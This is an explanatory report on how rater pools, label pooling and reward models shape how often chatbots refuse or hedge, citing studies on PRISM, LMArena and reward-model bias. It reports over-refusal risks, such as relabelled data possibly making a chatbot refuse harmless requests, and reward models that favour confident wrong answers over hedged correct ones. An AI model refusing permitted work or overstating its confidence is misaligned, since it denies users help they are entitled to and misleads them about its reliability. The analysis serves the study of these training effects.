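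He obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The largest effect was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six, including the one with the only model that had not been trained to act as a chatbot, showed no clear effect.

Users who continue a conversation after a refusal haven't necessarily accepted it. For one model, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a negative effect. Kireyev traced the apparent increase to persistent users who tried the refused request again. Other users might accept a refusal and leave because they have nothing more to ask. The variation between logs suggests that the user population matters, but the analysis did not compare users by country, age, gender or politics.

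### Do groups differ in their preference for refusals?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether preference for refusals varies by country, age, gender or political views when people see the same requests and answers. The closest cross-language evidence is the earlier comparison of ordinary answers with safer rewrites, which weren't necessarily refusals.

Studies of attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for data on how people react to refusals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research in which men, younger people and more educated people had more positive attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role. It also notes that people in Asian countries are more likely to see AI as good for society. But someone who is enthusiastic about AI might resent refusals because they get in the way, or accept them, trusting that there is a good reason for them.

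Existing data could provide a first test for some groups. About 23% of the PRISM pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed contrasted an informative answer with a refusal or very short reply. If the same share holds across PRISM's 27,172 comparisons, about 6,200 would be relevant, or four to five per rater. If each rater's labels are as correlated as assumed earlier, comparing men and women could detect a gap of about 4 percentage points, and comparing the British and American samples could detect one of 6 or 7.

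Coders would first need to separate refusals from short replies, which would leave fewer pairs and make the estimates less precise. The earlier cautions about raters who write their own prompts and about PRISM's small national samples also apply.

A new study could show the same request to every group and ask two questions. Raters would first say whether the model should provide the information. They would then choose between a bare refusal, an explained refusal and partial compliance, assuming the model will withhold the harmful detail. If Indian and American raters differed only on the first question, the developer would need to review its policy on which requests to refuse. If they differed only on the second, it could keep the same policy in both countries and change how the model declines.

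## From labels to model behaviour

When two groups of raters judge refusals differently, training can average out the difference or exaggerate it, depending largely on which group supplied more of the labels. This follows from arithmetic, but direct evidence is harder to find because few researchers have trained models on different groups' labels and compared the results.

### An example of pooling

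Suppose two groups of raters compare a refusal with an answer to the same request. Group 1 chooses the refusal 30% of the time and Group 2 chooses it 80% of the time. The developer puts all the labels into one dataset without recording who gave them. If Group 2 supplies 30% of the labels, the share favouring the refusal is

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80% = 45%.

The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the refusal a reward 0.20 below the answer's. If Group 2 supplies half the labels instead, the share favouring the refusal is 55% and the refusal's reward is 0.20 above the answer's, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

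The standard training objective multiplies the starting model's odds of refusing by exp(reward gap / β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for drifting from that model. The table shows how often the trained model refuses if the starting model refuses half the time.

| β | Group 2 supplies 30% of labels | Group 2 supplies 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
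| 0.05 | 2% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and as β gets smaller, it increasingly favours whichever reply won more than half of the labels. Refusals win the majority once Group 2 supplies more than 40% of the labels. Near that threshold, with β at 0.1, each extra percentage point of labels from Group 2 raises the refusal rate by about five percentage points.

Chance can also reverse the majority in a small set of labels. If the true share favouring refusals is 45% and the developer has only 100 independent labels, more than half will favour refusals about 13% of the time.

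The example assumes that only two replies are possible, that the reward model learns the pooled split exactly and that training reaches the ideal solution. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to give either reply before training. With β at 0.1, a model that initially refuses 5% of the time would end up refusing 0.7% or 28% of the time, instead of 12% or 88%.

In real training, a reward model's score for one refusal also depends on what it learned from thousands of other prompts. A language model can word a refusal in many ways, and the formula applies to each wording separately, so the overall refusal rate depends on all their scores. Developers usually stop training before it reaches the ideal solution, and they may rescale the rewards, which changes what a given β means. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but a small change in the rater pool can still have a large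 effect when raters are almost evenly split and β is small.

### What the reward model doesn't know about the raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's training data. In the example, the hidden context is the rater's group. Movva and colleagues cite this work when they say that standard RLHF does not explicitly model disagreement. They warn that mixing datasets with opposite preferences, such as HH-RLHF and LMArena on refusals, may cancel the preferences out or change the model in unexpected ways.

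A prompt's language can give some indication of the rater's group. If Brazilians write most of the Portuguese prompts in a dataset, a reward model can learn to apply Brazilian preferences to Portuguese prompts, even if the dataset has no country column. It is harder for the model to separate the preferences of two groups who both write in English.

Hidden disagreement can also make the result depend on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose 60% of raters rank a full answer first, partial compliance second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank partial compliance first, the refusal second and the full answer last. Every rater chooses consistently, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each of the three possible comparisons.

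| Reply | Wins against full answer | Wins against partial compliance | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Partial compliance | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to these labels rank the replies by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count, because the best fit makes each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Partial compliance gets a reward 0.31 higher than the full answer's, even though 60% of raters prefer the full answer. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, the trained model would be about 21 times as likely to comply partially as to answer in full.

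Suppose the developer leaves refusals out of the dataset. In the only remaining comparison, raters prefer the full answer to the hedged one by 60% to 40%, and the trained model is about 58 times as likely to answer in full as to hedge. Removing the refusal reverses the result even though no rater ranked it first. A developer who compares two rater pools should therefore check that both saw the same mix of replies.

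### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from different social groups and compared how the models behaved. Of the 1,095 people they recruited through Prolific, 563 lived in the United States, 525 lived in Germany and seven did not give a country. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, none of which measured hedging or refusal.

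All the prompts concerned gender. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes after being told, for example, to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy. The team translated the material into German with software and had a native speaker check it. Participants from every group rated answers from the same set, which avoids the problem of groups writing different prompts.

Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. The paper reports this difference as 18%, which is a difference in odds. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did.

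Country had no statistically significant effect on any of the five scales, but this is only weak evidence that Americans and Germans judge answers alike. For toxicity, the coefficient and p-value imply that the odds for German residents could plausibly be from 20% lower to 7% higher than for Americans, so the difference could be as large as the one between men and women. The team did not train separate models for the two countries, so we can't tell from this experiment whether country affects a trained model.

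For the groups it did compare, the team used DPO to train models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, starting from seven different models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers. The table averages the results across the seven starting models.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
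| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

All three differences were statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality the team trained for. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

The significance tests suggest that an eighth starting model would behave like the seven tested. They don't show that a new sample of liberals and conservatives would produce the same difference, because all seven models learned from the same people's labels. The study included only 138 Black participants, which limits the ethnicity comparison to about 690 ratings per scale from each group. A useful control would have been to split the raters at random and train a model on each half. If those models also differed by several points,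 politics or ethnicity would be a poor explanation for the gaps.

It is also unclear how the groups' ratings led to the models' behaviour. DPO trains a model on which of two answers scored higher. If conservatives scored every answer higher for emotional awareness by the same amount, the order would stay the same and the trained model should not change. The difference between the models must come from which answers each group ranked higher, how consistently its members ranked them, or chance. Members of each group often disagreed, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

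Ali and colleagues describe higher emotional awareness scores as improvements, but whether they are depends on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers. A model trained on one group's ratings would score higher if that group's idea of emotional awareness was closer to the judge's scoring, even if another group's idea was equally reasonable.

### How developers combine conflicting ratings

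In the same study, the way the team combined ratings had larger effects. Each answer had about three raters, and at least two disagreed on about 85% of answers. The team tried five ways of handling the disagreement and measured how far each reduced toxicity from the untrained model's level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest category | 0.229 |
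| Use the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that suppressing it weakens alignment. But the training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating left 5,475 toxicity ratings, majority voting left 1,761 (one per answer), and requiring full agreement left only about 260 answers. A model would learn little from so few answers even if disagreement were meaningless.

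The three middle methods are easier to compare because each keeps one rating per answer. Averaging clearly reduced toxicity more than majority voting, perhaps because a single rater who strongly objects can move an average but not a majority. Majority voting did little better than using one rater's score. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, so the team broke ties at random.

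Other technical choices also affected toxicity. Training on a five-point scale reduced it by 0.242, compared with 0.198 on a two-point scale, although the team also dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. When the team trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another, reduced it by 0.020. These effects are mostly larger than the 3.4-point difference between models trained on men's and women's ratings. A developer who changes the raters and the training method at the same time could easily attribute a change in behaviour to the wrong one.

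The team measured how toxic the models were, not how well they suited the people who had been outvoted, so none of these results shows that keeping every rating protects a minority. A refusal is rarely toxic, so a method that reduces toxicity might produce more refusals that some of those people dislike.

### Reversing 1,000 votes on refusals

Changing a small number of labels can strongly affect how a reward model treats refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, which strongly favour answers over refusals. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives its highest score to the best reply. The model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to prefer unsafe replies.

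The team then reversed the labels on the votes where the refusal feature described earlier was strongest, so that the refusal won. After 1,000 reversals, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, which means the new model still chose an unsafe reply more than half the time. Accuracy on the other questions did not fall significantly.

The researchers did not use the reward model to train a language model, so it is unclear how many more requests the resulting chatbot would refuse, or whether it would also start refusing harmless ones.

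Reversing the votes also affects how developers compare existing chatbots, because LMArena ranks models by the same votes. With the votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which means it would win about 66% of the time against an opponent it had previously beaten half the time. Chatbots that had looked worse because they refused harmful requests now ranked higher.

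The researchers call the original votes misaligned on safety grounds, but the voters presumably meant what they chose. Reversing their labels replaces their preference with the developer's, just as a strict rubric would. That is easy to defend for instructions to hurt someone, but harder for a borderline request that people in one country consider harmful and people in another do not. Developers who relabel data should therefore read the affected pairs and check whose votes they are overruling. They cannot check this by country for LMArena's votes, because the voters are anonymous.

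### Reward models still penalise doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models for bias against hedges. Four were recent and high-performing, and the fifth was an older model from the OpenAssistant project. The researchers took questions with known answers from four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and worded each answer either directly ("The answer is...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

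When both the direct and hedged versions of an answer were wrong, all five reward models preferred the direct one. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. Training with these models would therefore sometimes reward a chatbot more for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

The researchers partly corrected the bias without collecting new labels. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the question and answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, p, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer:

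corrected h = h − (p · h)p.

Here p · h measures how much of the hedging direction the answer contains. After the correction, the models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

In a related test, the team added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they could answer. Removing the directions associated with confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, apparently because some of the second model's preference for confidence had been justified. Removing half as much left the second model's correlation almost unchanged.

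Fein and colleagues used mainly factual and mathematical questions, so their results provide little evidence about advice that depends on a user's circumstances. They did not study who labelled the training data or test whether chatbots trained with these reward models became overconfident. The bias is consistent with the small preference for unhedged text that Zhou and colleagues found in older human labels, but it can't be traced to raters in any country.

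The bias could still affect countries differently. If a reward model that penalises "I think" also penalised the equivalent phrase in Japanese, it would mark down wording that Japanese readers may consider ordinary. Recruiting Japanese raters would not fix this if their labels made up only a small part of the training data. A developer would need to test hedged and direct answers in each language.

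### Do raters' traits pass through neutral conversations?

Models can pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. In work on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues (2025) made one model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. Raters' choices between replies to a neutral question might likewise carry traces of their culture, so a developer who trains only on everyday conversations might not avoid cultural differences.

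An informal experiment, posted to an online forum without peer review, tested this with PRISM. The researchers took conversations that participants had started on any subject, leaving out those about values or controversy. They chose about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They then used DPO to train four copies of a very small model (half a billion parameters), each on one country's pairs.

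The style comparison used 150 replies from the American model and 140 from the British one, all to the same 30 neutral prompts. Only three of 22 style features differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. Hedging was among the features that did not differ reliably. A classifier identified which model wrote a reply 52.7% of the time, with a margin of 9.6 points, so it did no better than guessing.

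Even the three small differences may not reflect nationality. Testing 22 features at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive by chance. Each model also wrote about five replies to each prompt, and these are not fully independent. The experiment did not compare two models trained on different samples of Americans, which might differ just as much.

To test whether the models had also absorbed opinions, the researchers compared each model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own slightly worse. All four differences were within the margin of error. Every model was closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion,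 which suggests that the starting model's earlier training mattered more than the raters.

The experiment found no good evidence that neutral conversations transmit raters' culture, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. A larger model trained on more labels might behave differently. The researchers did not test refusals, which would rarely come up in neutral conversations. The direct route is more concerning for hedges and refusals, because raters compare those features openly and training rewards whichever they choose.

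### What each remedy does to a minority

The pooling example can show how different remedies affect a group with fewer labels. In the next table, the minority supplies 30% of the labels. This minority is either Group 2, which wants more refusals than the majority, or Group 1, which wants fewer. The table gives the trained model's refusal rates, with β at 0.1 and even starting odds.

| Method | Minority wants more refusals (Group 2) | Minority wants fewer refusals (Group 1) |
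|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 12% | 99.8% |
| Take a majority vote of five raters on each pair | 2% | Over 99.9% |
| Give the two groups equal weight | 88% | 88% |
| Train a separate model for each group | 0.02% for Group 1, over 99.9% for Group 2 | 0.02% for Group 1, over 99.9% for Group 2 |

Keeping every label is better for the minority than a majority vote, because the minority's labels still affect the reward gap. But the result is still one model for everyone, and the minority usually loses. Ali and colleagues mention soft labels, which record the split among raters instead of a single winner. On their own, soft labels have the same effect as keeping every label, because a soft label of 45:55 produces the same reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula as 45 votes for one reply and 55 for the other.

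Keeping raters' disagreement in the data helps a minority more if the developer uses it to find contested prompts. With a model that predicts each rater's judgement, the developer can tell whether an average reward gap near zero reflects mild preferences or strong, opposing ones. The developer could then review the disputed refusals or offer partial compliance, which each group may prefer to the reply it likes least.

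Weighting can correct for a vendor that recruited too few raters from one group. If Group 2 makes up half of a chatbot's users but supplied 30% of the labels, giving it half the weight is reasonable. If it also makes up 30% of users, equal weight lets the minority decide, and the other 70% get a model that refuses 88% of the time. If Group 1, which wants fewer refusals, is the minority instead, equal weight lowers the refusal rate only from 99.8% to 88%, because Group 2's preference is more lopsided. Weighting also magnifies noise. Raising a group from 30% to half of the total weight reduces the effective number of labels by about 16%. Raising one from 3% to half reduces it by about 88%, which is a serious problem for countries with few raters.

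Separate reward models give each group what most of its members prefer, if the developer can tell which group a user belongs to. But they hide disagreement within each group. Although 30% of Group 1's labels favoured the refusal, that group's model almost never gives it. Country is a poor way to assign people to these models, since many Brazilians may have preferences closer to the average Indian rater's than to the average Brazilian's.

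A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group and then build one chatbot that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) call their version of this approach MaxMin-RLHF. Whether it protects a minority depends on how the developer compares satisfaction between groups, and preference labels don't provide that comparison. The labels determine only the difference between a group's rewards for two responses, so the developer has to choose where to set zero for each group. If the developer sets every group's reward for the answer to zero, only Group 1 loses from a refusal, and the method produces Group 1's model. Setting the reward for the refusal to zero instead produces Group 2's model. If each group's two rewards average zero, the chatbot refuses half the time.

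Personalisation adjusts the model to each user without assigning people to groups. Movva and colleagues tested a limited form of it on Community Alignment. They estimated average preferences from the less active half of the raters. For each of the more active raters, they then used one to 16 conversations to adjust only the preference between paragraphs and lists, leaving the others at the average. With 16 conversations, this improved predictions of the rater's other choices by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, choosing those with the clearest contrast between paragraphs and lists worked better than choosing at random.

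The researchers suggest personalising only low-risk features, so that users can get the format they like without hearing only political views they agree with. The amount of hedging might qualify, provided that answers still show real uncertainty to people who dislike hedges. Refusals of dangerous requests would be too risky to personalise, because the people most eager to remove them may include those who intend harm. Personalisation also starts from the average, so a new user from a minority gets the majority's settings until the model has enough data on her choices.

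If written rules replace preference labels, a minority's share of the rater pool no longer matters. Ali and colleagues warn that fixed principles can impose a narrow set of values. A minority that had no part in writing them may do worse than it would under pooled labels. But rules can distinguish between kinds of request, which a single refusal rate can't. They might require a model to refuse requests for help hurting someone and to answer questions about contraception or alcohol law, while leaving the wording of refusals and answers to personal preference.
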